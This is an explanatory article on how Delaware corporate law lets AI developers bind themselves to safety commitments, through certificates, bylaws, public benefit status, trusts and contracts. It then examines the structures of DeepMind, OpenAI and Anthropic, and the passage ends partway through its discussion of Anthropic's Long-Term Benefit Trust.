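# Binding an AI developer through its bylaws and certificate of incorporation

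## How a company can bind itself in law

Several companies that build advanced AI systems have promised to put safety, or the benefit of humanity, ahead of profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than most by writing parts of that promise into legal documents. A promise in a legal document can bind a company even after its leaders leave or no longer wish to keep it. How firmly it does so depends on who can amend the document and whether anyone can go to court when the company breaks it.

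Both companies incorporated in Delaware. An American company may incorporate in any state, wherever it operates, and courts then apply that state's law to the dealings between its directors, officers and stockholders. Suppose the founders of a Delaware developer want a rule that nobody may release a model the company has found dangerous unless a safety body consents. They first have to choose which document to put the rule in.

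### The order of documents

The Delaware General Corporation Law ranks above all of a company's own documents, and no company can vote to change it. The certificate of incorporation ranks next. A company files it with the state at its founding, and it sets out the company's purposes, its classes of shares and any special limits on its directors. The bylaws rank below the certificate and contain the internal rules on meetings, votes, officers and committees. The board's resolutions rank below the bylaws, and internal policies rank last. A developer's safety framework, its written policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, is normally an internal policy. Whoever had the authority to adopt it can rewrite it, unless a higher-ranking document provides otherwise.

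The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter ranks a company's certificate of incorporation above its bylaws. Under section 102(b)(1), founders may put into the certificate any provision for managing the business or limiting the powers of directors or stockholders, as long as it is not contrary to Delaware law. Section 109(b) allows bylaws to cover nearly as wide a range of subjects, but they must be consistent with both the law and the certificate. If a bylaw required the safety body's consent to a release and the certificate expressly left every release to the board's sole judgment, the certificate would prevail.

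The ranking matters because under section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business and affairs, or directs their management, unless the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. A bylaw cannot create an exception. If the certificate does, the people it names exercise the board's powers and carry its duties to the extent the certificate specifies. Founders could in principle use this to give the decision on dangerous models to people who are not directors. Those people would also take on the corresponding duties, although section 102(b)(7) allows the certificate to shield them, like directors, from some claims for damages.

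Directors owe fiduciary duties, meaning that they must act for those they serve and not for themselves. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to the law, describes these as duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to decisions that loyal and careful directors make. An ordinary board may therefore hold back a profitable model if its members honestly believe that this serves the company, but a later board that honestly disagrees may release it.

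A board can give a safety committee real authority. Section 141(c)(2) allows a committee to exercise nearly all the powers of the board, to the extent that a board resolution or the bylaws provide, but the committee cannot amend the bylaws or approve matters on which the statute requires a stockholder vote. Every member must be a director, so a panel of outside scientists can advise the board but cannot exercise its powers. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on the panel in good faith, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care.

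### Choosing and removing directors

Since the board decides most things, the power to choose its members often matters more than any rule the members must follow. By default, stockholders hold that power. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause, so they could remove a director who blocks a release they want. If the directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need cause, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

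Founders can change this through share classes. Section 151(a), in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, permits classes with full, limited or no voting powers, on terms stated in the certificate or in a board resolution that the certificate authorises. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151*, a teaching text, gives the example of Facebook, Google and Twitter, which issued shares with ten votes each to their founders and shares with one vote or none to the public.

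Classes of stock can keep founders in charge, but they can also give someone else control over board seats. Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code allows the certificate of incorporation to give one class the right to elect one or more directors, and to give those directors more votes than the others. On a board of five, one director with five votes would outvote the other four, who have one vote each. When a class elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. A class can consist of a single share, whose holder alone can then elect those directors and remove them without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust relies on this part of the law, holding a special share that lets it elect a number of the company's directors.

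Section 102(d) of the Delaware Code also lets most provisions of a certificate of incorporation depend on facts outside the document, including a determination by any person or body. Section 151(a) has a matching rule for the voting powers of shares. A certificate could, for instance, give a class of shares extra votes once an independent evaluator finds that a model has crossed a stated danger threshold. The certificate has to set out clearly how the finding affects its terms, and a dangerous model is hard to define.

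### Who can change the documents

Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, governs changes to a certificate once a company has sold shares. The board must first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it, except on minor matters such as a change of name. The need for both approvals is the main reason a rule in the certificate is harder to change than a rule in the bylaws. The protection is weaker where one investor, or a few acting together, holds enough votes both to elect the board and to approve the amendment.

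Section 242(b)(2) also gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would change its powers, preferences or special rights for the worse, even if its shares otherwise carry no vote on amendments. The holder of a single special share can therefore block an amendment that would take away the share's rights. But this protection covers only the rights of the shares. Section 242(a) expressly permits a company to alter its purposes, so a company could weaken its safety purpose by the ordinary vote without changing the special share's rights. Founders who want the holder of that share to protect the safety purpose as well have to give the holder an explicit veto over changes to it.

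The certificate can also require a larger majority of stockholders or directors than the statute does, for any corporate action, under Section 102(b)(4). Section 242(b)(4) makes such a requirement as hard to remove as it is to meet. If the certificate requires 80% of the votes for some step, deleting that requirement also takes at least 80%. A drafter still has to consider mergers, since a merger can amend the surviving company's certificate.

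The Delaware General Assembly most recently revised this law in June 2026, through *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's summary, *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), lists three targeted changes, in force since August 1, 2026. The only one that affects section 242 clarifies which vote applies when certain companies change their number of authorised shares. The rules on class votes and higher majorities did not change.

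Bylaws are easier to change than the certificate. Under section 109(a) of the Delaware Code, the stockholders can adopt, amend or repeal bylaws by themselves. The certificate may give the directors the same power, and many certificates do, but the stockholders always keep theirs. If the founders of a company with such a certificate put their release rule in the bylaws, the board could repeal it at any time, and the stockholders could repeal it at a meeting.

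### What a bylaw may command: *CA v. AFSCME*

Besides being easy to repeal, a bylaw is limited in what it may order the board to do. The leading case on that limit began in March 2008, when the pension plan of AFSCME, a public employees' union, proposed a bylaw for CA, Inc., a company in which it held stock. Under the bylaw, the board "shall cause the corporation to reimburse" the reasonable election expenses of any stockholder who ran candidates for the board and got at least one of them elected. The bylaw applied only when fewer than half of the seats were contested, and it capped the payment at the amount the company had spent on the election.

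CA wanted to leave the proposed bylaw out of the voting papers it sent to its stockholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that had to decide whether to object, received conflicting opinions from two Delaware law firms. It asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether the bylaw was a proper subject for stockholders to act on and whether, if adopted, it would break Delaware law. Justice Jacobs (2008), writing for the whole court in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan*, answered yes to both questions.

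On the first question, CA argued that any limit on the directors' power belongs in the certificate, because section 102(b)(1) provides for such limits there. Jacobs rejected this. Nearly every bylaw limits the board in some way, he reasoned, so the argument would abolish the stockholders' power to make bylaws altogether. He drew a different distinction. Bylaws may define the process by which a board decides, but it is not their function to dictate particular business decisions. The court had in 1985 upheld a strict example of a process rule, a stockholder bylaw that required every director to attend and to approve before the board could act. Stockholders could likewise use a bylaw to abolish a committee that the board had created by resolution, without trespassing on section 141(a). (A safety committee that exists only by resolution is exposed in just this way.)

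AFSCME's bylaw read like an order to spend money, but Jacobs treated it as a process bylaw because its aim and effect were to regulate how stockholders elect directors. The spending alone did not change that, since a bylaw that made directors meet in person at headquarters would also require the company to pay for their travel. He declined to draw a general line between process bylaws and other bylaws, and ruled only on this one.

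The bylaw failed on the second question. Jacobs gave the example of a group tied to a competitor that got a minority of directors elected in order to obtain the company's secrets. The board's fiduciary duties might then require it to refuse reimbursement, but the bylaw would require it to pay. The directors could decide what amount was reasonable, but not whether to pay. Jacobs relied on two earlier cases in which boards had restricted their own powers. In *Paramount v. QVC*, the court struck down a merger term that stopped directors from talking to a rival bidder. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro*, it struck down a takeover defence that a newly elected board could not have lifted for six months. In his view, it made no difference that stockholders rather than directors were now imposing the restriction.

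AFSCME replied that the bylaw removed the subject from the board's discretion, so the directors had no duty left to breach. Jacobs called this argument more semantic than substantive. He said the drafters could have reserved the directors' full power to refuse payment where their duties required it, and a court could then have reviewed any refusal. They could also seek to put the rule in the certificate or ask the legislature to change the law. The legislature later changed it by adding section 113, which expressly permits bylaws on reimbursing election expenses. That section covers only those expenses, so the court's reasoning still applies to bylaws on other subjects.

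The founders could write their release rule as a bylaw requiring a written safety assessment, a waiting period and a unanimous board vote before each release, which would look like a rule about process. If the bylaw instead flatly forbade release without an outside body's consent, it would look like it was making the decision itself. It would also bind directors even when their duties might call for a release. An exception for fiduciary duties would fix that second problem, but it would also return the final decision to the board.

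The court judged AFSCME's bylaw in the abstract and had to consider every situation that might arise, which is a reason not to read the case too broadly. In an ordinary lawsuit, Jacobs noted, a court presumes that a bylaw is valid and, if possible, interprets it consistently with the law. A safety bylaw might therefore fare better in a dispute over an actual release than AFSCME's did on hypothetical facts.

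### The public benefit corporation

Besides settling who decides and by what steps, founders can change what the directors are supposed to aim at by making the company a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit company whose certificate names one or more specific public benefits. A public benefit can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such, so making advanced AI safe for humanity would easily qualify.

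Under Section 365(a), the board's central duty is to manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate. The statute does not rank these three or set a minimum weight for any of them. A board can therefore say that it has struck a balance whether it delays a model for a year on safety grounds or releases it on schedule.

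Section 365(b) makes directors' balancing decisions hard to challenge. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in such a decision if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The public benefit provisions do not create a duty to the people who are meant to benefit. Under Section 365(c), owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of liability, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A company that wants to strengthen the duty can therefore change this rule in its certificate.

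PBC status mainly permits directors to put safety first, and gives those who want to a good answer to stockholders who complain of lost profit. It does little to make unwilling directors do so. Under section 366, the company must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years that covers its objectives, the standards by which it measures progress, and an assessment of its success. The public has no right to see this statement unless the certificate or the bylaws require the company to publish it.

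Even in ordinary companies, the right to enforce the certificate and bylaws in court is limited. Section 111 of the Delaware Code allows suits over these documents in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for company disputes, but the person suing needs a legal interest in the matter. A stockholder may sue directly when the company has infringed the stockholder's own rights, such as the right to vote. When directors have harmed the company itself, a stockholder may bring a derivative suit on its behalf. The stockholder must have held shares at the time of the harm, and must usually first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. Employees, customers and members of the public have no such rights merely because a decision affects them.

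Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Plaintiffs would therefore need $10 billion of stock in a private company worth $500 billion, but only $2 million once the same company listed its shares. Either way, only investors can sue, and they may have little reason to complain that a board favoured profit over safety.

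In 2020 the legislature made PBC status easier to adopt and to drop. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) had required holders of two-thirds of the outstanding stock to approve an ordinary company's conversion to a PBC. Sullivan & Cromwell (2020), a law firm, reported that the amendments cut the required vote to a majority, both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one. The amendments also ended a special right for objecting stockholders to demand cash for their shares. According to an analysis on JD Supra, that right appears to have deterred some companies from converting.

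The legislature reworded the limit on lawsuits at the same time. The earlier version, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), let stockholders with at least 2% of the shares bring a derivative suit. The current version bars anyone below the threshold from bringing "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balancing duty.

These changes probably helped PBC status spread, but they made it a weaker commitment. Unless its certificate requires more, a company can now drop its public benefit purpose by the same vote it needs for most other amendments. Founders who want the status to last have to write a higher voting threshold, or a veto for a particular share class, into the certificate.

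### Non-profits, trusts, LLCs and contracts

A company can also be controlled by an organisation that has no investors, such as a non-profit corporation that owns the shares that elect the company's board. Section 114 of the Delaware Code defines this kind of non-profit as one without membership interests, so nobody holds a share in its profits or a right to distributions of its assets. If the non-profit is a charity, its directors must pursue its charitable purpose. A state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, supervises charities and can sue to protect their assets. A charity with operations or assets in several states may answer to more than one attorney general. Donors and the public usually cannot sue, so enforcement depends heavily on whether an attorney general has the time and the will to act.

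Under section 242(b)(3) of the Delaware Code, a majority of all the members of a charity's governing body can amend its certificate, with no outside vote unless the certificate requires one. The directors are constrained mainly by charity law, which limits their freedom to divert assets from the purpose for which the charity holds them. Section 363 of the Delaware Code also forbids a non-profit corporation to merge with a public benefit corporation. The charity controls the company only indirectly. It chooses the company's directors, but they owe their duties under the company's own certificate, and the charity loses control if it loses its votes.

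A purpose trust can fill the same role without being a charity. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue, so Delaware law lets the trust document name a person to enforce it. If the document names nobody, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone. The trustees can hold a special share and use its votes for the stated purpose. The weak points are the terms on which people can amend the trust, the choice of trustees, and the independence of the enforcer. An outsider who believes the trustees have abandoned the purpose may be able to complain only to the enforcer or the court.

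Founders can also avoid the corporate form. A limited liability company (LLC) runs under an operating agreement, a contract among its members, and Delaware gives the members unusual freedom in writing it. They can put a non-profit in sole charge, cap what investors earn, and restrict or eliminate the managers' fiduciary duties, though they cannot remove the basic contractual duty of good faith and fair dealing. An operating agreement can therefore explicitly put a mission before investors' returns, without the balancing that a PBC board must perform. The members can also remove the mission later by amending the agreement. The agreement usually specifies who may amend it, and if it doesn't, every member must consent.

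Lastly, a company can make a binding promise to an outsider, such as a customer, an investor or a government, through a contract. The other party can sue to enforce the contract, and the company cannot amend it alone. Unlike most of the internal documents, a contract can therefore be enforced by someone who does not depend on the board. However, the other party can agree to drop the promise or choose not to enforce it. A contract that restricts directors too much may also conflict with the rule from *QVC* and *Quickturn*, although the law on such contracts with stockholders has changed since Vice Chancellor Laster's ruling in *Moelis*, and section 122(18) of the Delaware Code now permits some of them.

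The table sets out the default position for each instrument; the documents of a particular company may differ.

| Instrument | What it can bind | Who can amend it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The board, the officers and the stockholders; it can move decisions away from the board | The board and a majority of the voting stock together, or a higher vote if the certificate requires one | Stockholders, in the Court of Chancery |
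| Share class | The make-up of the board, and any action over which the class has a veto | The board and the stockholders, with the consent of the class if the change harms its rights | Holders of the class |
| Bylaws | Procedure for the board, its committees and stockholder meetings | The stockholders, and also the board if the certificate allows | Stockholders |
| Board resolution or internal policy | Officers and staff | The board, or whoever adopted the policy | The board; stockholders only if a departure also breaches a legal duty |
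| PBC status | The aims that directors must balance | The board and a majority of the voting stock, unless the certificate requires more | Holders of 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, of $2 million in shares if that is less |
| Non-profit control | The non-profit's directors directly; the company through its shares | The non-profit's governing body, within the limits of charity law | The attorney general, where the non-profit is a charity |
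| Purpose trust | The trustees, and the way they vote their shares | Whoever the trust document empowers, or a court | The enforcer whom the document names or the court appoints |
| LLC operating agreement | Managers and members, including their duties to each other | Whoever the agreement empowers; otherwise all members | Parties to the agreement |
| Contract with an outsider | The company, as far as the directors' duties allow | Both parties together | The other party |

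## The first designs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, 2014 to 2022

### DeepMind's agreement with Google

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, tried to bind its new owner by contract. 9to5Google, drawing on an article in the magazine *1843*, reported that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Under the agreement, if DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most kinds of work, an ethics board would have sole control of it. The agreement also prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property.

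If this account is right, DeepMind had obtained something stronger than a veto on release, since a body other than Google's board would have made every decision about DeepMind's most powerful system. But the account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the transaction. The companies did not disclose who sat on the ethics board, although rumour put all three of DeepMind's founders on it. The contract also had a weakness that was hard to avoid. Once Google owned DeepMind, it controlled the other party to the agreement and could replace any DeepMind directors who tried to hold Google to it. Unless the ethics board had its own right to sue, nobody independent of Google could have enforced the agreement.

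DeepMind's managers later asked for legal independence as well. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report on the negotiations. The managers had proposed a partial spin-out from Google and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Either would have required the owner's consent, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

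The Verge identified this body as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. A DeepMind spokesperson told it that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support." Alphabet chose to give its subsidiary that autonomy and could withdraw it. DeepMind's founders had their best chance to demand a lasting structure before they sold the company.

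### OpenAI's non-profit certificate

OpenAI's founders were also thinking of Google. They believed that a company answerable to shareholders must not build AGI, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal experts, non-profit representatives and former OpenAI employees. The founders set OpenAI up as a non-profit, which has no shareholders.

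OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015. The *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's attorney general includes a copy. The certificate limits OpenAI to charitable and educational purposes. Its specific purpose is to fund work on AI technology, from the first research to distribution. What comes of that work is to benefit the public, and OpenAI is to seek to open-source it "when applicable." The clause mentions neither safety nor AGI. If anything, the passage on open source favours releasing a dangerous model over withholding it, although "when applicable" left the directors room to keep one private.

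The better-known purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, came later, in an amendment that *Not for Private Gain* dates to April 23, 2020. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, presents this wording as a commitment that OpenAI made as a non-profit from 2015, but the certificate filed that year does not contain it. Anyone who argues that OpenAI departed from the purpose its first donors gave money for has to start from the 2015 text.

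The strongest term in OpenAI's 2015 certificate is that its assets are "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. None of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI dissolves, any assets left after paying its debts must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

The certificate left the question of control to the bylaws, which took effect on January 4, 2016. The bylaws made the sitting directors the organisation's only members, and only members could elect directors, remove them or amend the bylaws. The certificate, which outranks the bylaws, provides that OpenAI has no members, but the same few people held the power either way. The board could have between one and seven directors. On a full board, four directors made a quorum, and three of those four could carry an ordinary decision. The board could delegate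 most of its powers to a committee of directors, but a committee that included outsiders could only advise and carry out the board's decisions.

Nobody outside the board could therefore remove a director or block a change to the bylaws. This protected the directors from investors, but also made the mission depend on a handful of people choosing good successors. Outside oversight came from the attorneys general, and in California it was slow to begin. Charities there had to register within thirty days of receiving assets. OpenAI reported first receiving assets on January 7, 2016, and the attorney general's office stamped its registration form on August 28, 2017.

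### The OpenAI Charter

In 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, which set out the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve a safe and beneficial result. It expected to publish less research because of safety and security concerns, which already departed somewhat from the open-source aim in its certificate of incorporation.

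OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It feared that developers close to AGI might compete so hard that they had no time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

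It is hard to see how anyone could have made OpenAI keep this promise to assist a rival. The OpenAI Charter was not part of the certificate or the bylaws, so OpenAI could rewrite it without a stockholder vote, a state filing or anybody's consent. It was also not a contract, because no other developer had given anything in return or acquired a right to OpenAI's help. Its terms would have caused trouble even in a binding document. OpenAI did not specify who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned or how anyone would estimate the rival's chance of success, and it left the form of the assistance to future agreements.

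OpenAI also declared in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," but publishing that statement could not give everyone the right to sue it. The directors' enforceable duty to pursue the charity's purpose came from the certificate of incorporation and charity law.

A statement of principles can still matter in court as evidence. Frazier notes that case law in California and Delaware allows judges to look beyond the text of an organisation's articles in a dispute over whether it has followed them. An attorney general could use the OpenAI Charter to show what OpenAI understood its purpose to be, especially after the 2020 amendment, which adopted almost the same language. A company can also make such principles binding by writing them into an enforceable document, as OpenAI did a year later.

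### The capped-profit company

OpenAI said it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI had raised $130.5 million from donors as a non-profit. As a charity without stock, it could not sell shares, so in March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money.

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a form in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money but normally have no say in management. The general partner was OpenAI GP, LLC, which the non-profit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled. Investors and employees held limited partners' interests. The non-profit's board therefore had ultimate control, and an investor could not gain control simply by putting in more money than everyone else. In a California filing, OpenAI (2020) reported that the non-profit had contributed tangible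 and intangible assets to the partnership. After that, the non-profit owned less of the technology directly and depended on its control of the partnership to decide what happened to that technology.

OpenAI added conflict-of-interest rules that allowed only a minority of the non-profit's directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including payouts to investors and employees. The rules did not cover a director's wish to keep the company growing, or friendships with people who held stakes.

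Investors and employees also had to sign agreements that the partnership's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. A notice on the cover of Aestas, LLC (2023), the amended operating agreement of a vehicle through which employees held interests in OpenAI, states that the duty to the mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." The company might never make a profit, and it could put all its cash flow into research without any obligation to its members. Frazier quotes the same statement of priority from the operating agreement of OpenAI LP.

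This gave the OpenAI Charter a legal role it had lacked on its own. The members had now accepted in writing that profit came second. If OpenAI had delayed a lucrative model for safety reasons and an investor had sued, the company could have cited the agreement that the investor had signed. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain stressed that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such primary duty to the mission by default.

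The agreement did much less to help anyone trying to force management to put safety first. Investors and employees held the contractual rights, and they stood to gain from higher profits. Employees might also have cared about the mission, but under the Aestas agreement a member who left lost every unit unless they signed a general release of claims against the company within 60 days. The manager, OpenAI GP, LLC, also signed the 2023 agreement on behalf of the existing members as their attorney-in-fact, with Sam Altman signing as its chief executive. In practice, enforcing the mission was left to the non-profit's board and the attorneys general who supervised it.

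### How the cap worked

OpenAI capped each investor's return at a multiple of the amount invested, and everything above the cap belonged to the non-profit. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would receive the other $2 billion.

A cap this high matters only if the company succeeds on an extraordinary scale. OpenAI's leaders thought that was possible, and expected AGI to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and employees. They used the cap to offer a return that could attract capital while keeping most of that value for the public.

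OpenAI negotiated the multiple in advance with each limited partner and expected it to fall in later rounds, though many readers took 100 to be the cap for everyone. Fortune (2019) reported that the first round included Khosla Ventures but not Microsoft, which invested that July. The online note *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* points out that no formula tied the later caps to OpenAI's valuation, and that Altman put the figure in "single digits" in 2021. At a multiple of nine, for instance, a $1 billion investment could return up to $9 billion. A later investor who put in a large sum at a low multiple could therefore have a claim to far more money than an early one with a high multiple.

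OpenAI could also loosen the cap. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article in *The Economist*, a rule change would raise it by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, the limit on the $10 million investment would reach about $2.1 billion after four increases and about $6.2 billion after ten. The non-profit would receive nothing from that stake until returns passed the raised limit. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*.

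OpenAI hoped that limiting profits would also weaken the pressure to put profit before safety. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that caps do this. Large technology companies often invest in AI developers to get early access to technology or to build markets for their own products, and a cap on financial returns does not limit those gains. An investor can also profit through a separate commercial agreement with the developer. Microsoft, for example, became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune that OpenAI had the option but not the obligation to license any given technology, so the non-profit could in principle refuse Microsoft, though it needed Microsoft's money.

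Weiss adds that a cap may make investors more cautious in an unhelpful way, because holders whose gains are limited have less reason to give up value today for a larger return later, as stricter safety standards can require. This objection seems weaker against a 100-fold cap than against a single-digit one, since a 100-fold cap leaves an investor plenty to gain for most of a company's life. Neither argument affects the cap's other function, deciding who would get the money if OpenAI became enormously profitable. The cap could have done that well without changing any decision about a model.

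### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) separated that second function from the rest of OpenAI's structure, so that any company could adopt it. It proposed that AI developers sign a contract in advance to donate a large part of any extremely high profits they might one day earn from AI. It measured those profits as a share of world economic output. The share a company had to donate would rise in steps, as income tax rates do, and a company with ordinary profits would owe nothing.

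If world output were $100 trillion a year, a clause requiring a company to donate 20% of its profits above 1% of world output would apply to annual profits above $1 trillion. A company would owe nothing on profits of $500 billion, but $200 billion a year on profits of $2 trillion. OpenAI's cap limited how much each investor could receive over time, whereas this obligation would fall on the company's annual profit, whoever owned the shares.

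Directors who promise to give away a fortune may be breaching their duty to stockholders. In response, the proposal first cites section 122(9) of the Delaware Code, which allows a corporation to make donations for the public welfare or charitable purposes. Delaware courts have upheld corporate gifts of reasonable size, and the business judgment rule favours the directors who approve them. A company that signs the clause may also benefit at once through public goodwill, easier recruitment or better relations with governments. The expected cost at signing is small, because few companies will ever earn enough to trigger the clause. Directors could therefore honestly conclude that the bargain helps stockholders.

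This argument is persuasive if a court judges the promise by what the directors knew when they made it, but less secure if the court looks at the payment. In *Theodora Holding v. Henderson*, a 1969 case on a gift of stock to a charitable foundation, the Court of Chancery treated the limits on tax deductions for corporate gifts as a helpful guide to what was reasonable. A donation of hundreds of billions of dollars would be far larger than any that Delaware judges have considered.

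A company could also avoid paying what it promised by reinvesting its income to keep reported profits low, or by moving the profitable business to an affiliate that never signed. It might argue that it received nothing in exchange for its promise, and courts do not ordinarily enforce such a promise as a contract. Drafters can address some of these problems by defining profit broadly, binding affiliates and making the promise to a named party who gives something in return. That party would still need the will and the means to sue one of the richest organisations in history. Critics can also reasonably ask why a private promise is better than a tax, which applies to every developer and does not disadvantage the one that volunteers. The main reply is that a company can sign a contract now, without waiting for governments to agree.

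Even a perfectly enforceable clause requiring a company to give the public a share of its proceeds would not restrict how the company earned them. The company would still decide whether to release a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's public benefit purpose

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a single Delaware public benefit corporation. This was simpler than OpenAI's structure, which placed a charity above a company with capped returns. Investors bought shares in Anthropic itself, and their profits were not capped.

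Weiss doubts that public benefit status added much protection, given the discretion that directors of an ordinary corporation already have. Investors in start-ups also seldom sue directors, partly because suing would damage the investors' reputation with other founders. Public benefit status could still matter if a delay clearly hurt stockholders even over the long term, because directors of an ordinary corporation would struggle to defend the delay.

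Anthropic's original purpose was broad. In its 2021 certificate of incorporation, the company's specific public benefit was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Every later certificate up to 2024 replaced that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity." Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the wording from certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware.

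The change was small but probably helped directors who wanted to hold a model back. Almost any useful product could count as a technological improvement, so under the first version a director could defend a quick release by pointing to its benefits. The later wording gives better support to a director who fears lasting harm. Neither version mentions safety or puts the public benefit above profit, and both assume that Anthropic will develop advanced AI itself. OpenAI had at least declared that it could fulfil its mission by helping somebody else, so a promise to stand aside for a safer competitor would fit less easily into Anthropic's purpose than into OpenAI's.

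The two companies' purposes also differed in who could enforce them. OpenAI's non-profit answered to attorneys general for its use of charitable assets. Anthropic was not a charity, so no attorney general had that role, and only its larger stockholders could sue to enforce its public benefit clause.

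## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 to mid-2026

Anthropic's public benefit clause let its directors weigh safety against profit, but stockholders still elected the directors, and only stockholders could sue them. In 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust to correct this. Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that reflect how a deal might hurt them, but members of the public whom a dangerous AI system might harm have no deal with its developer. An ordinary board does not answer to them either. Anthropic therefore made the Trust a stockholder with the power to choose directors and almost no financial interest in the company.

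Anthropic had started on the idea two years earlier, when it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A investment round. (Start-ups raise money in lettered rounds, and investors in each round usually receive their own series of preferred stock.) The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to test and redraft the design with outside lawyers.

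### The Class T shares

When Anthropic closed its Series C round in May 2023, it amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T, a class of shares that only the Trust holds. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, sets out the terms. All three had been Anthropic's outside counsel on the project, so they knew the documents well but were not neutral. Class T shares carry only a very small claim on the company's money. Their value lies in the right to elect and remove directors, at first one of five, then two, and finally three. Anthropic also created a board seat for investors in the Series C and later rounds.

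Anthropic gave two reasons for handing over the seats gradually. It thought a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. It also wanted time to correct mistakes in a design that nobody had tried.

The Class T shares also entitle the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. From July 2024, for instance, Anthropic had to give them five calendar days to intervene before it sold or transferred stock with half or more of the total voting power. Notice is weaker than a veto because the trustees still need some other power to respond.

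None of the published terms lets the trustees decide whether Anthropic releases a model. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in ordinary business at all. It expected them to use their choice of directors to make sure that the company's leaders checked new models for catastrophic risks and did not simply race to be first. If the board decided to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, they could replace the directors they had elected, but the release might well happen before the new directors took their seats. (The trustees also have a part in overseeing Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.)

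### Why a purpose trust, and who can enforce it

The lawyers needed a legal owner for the Class T shares that would not work for anyone's profit. A purpose trust suited them because its trustees serve a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. In this case, the aim is the same as Anthropic's own. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public benefit purpose. They therefore cannot pursue safety without regard for investors' financial interests.

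Besides its five voting trustees, the Trust has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers. Its role is to ensure that Delaware courts and Delaware law govern any dispute.

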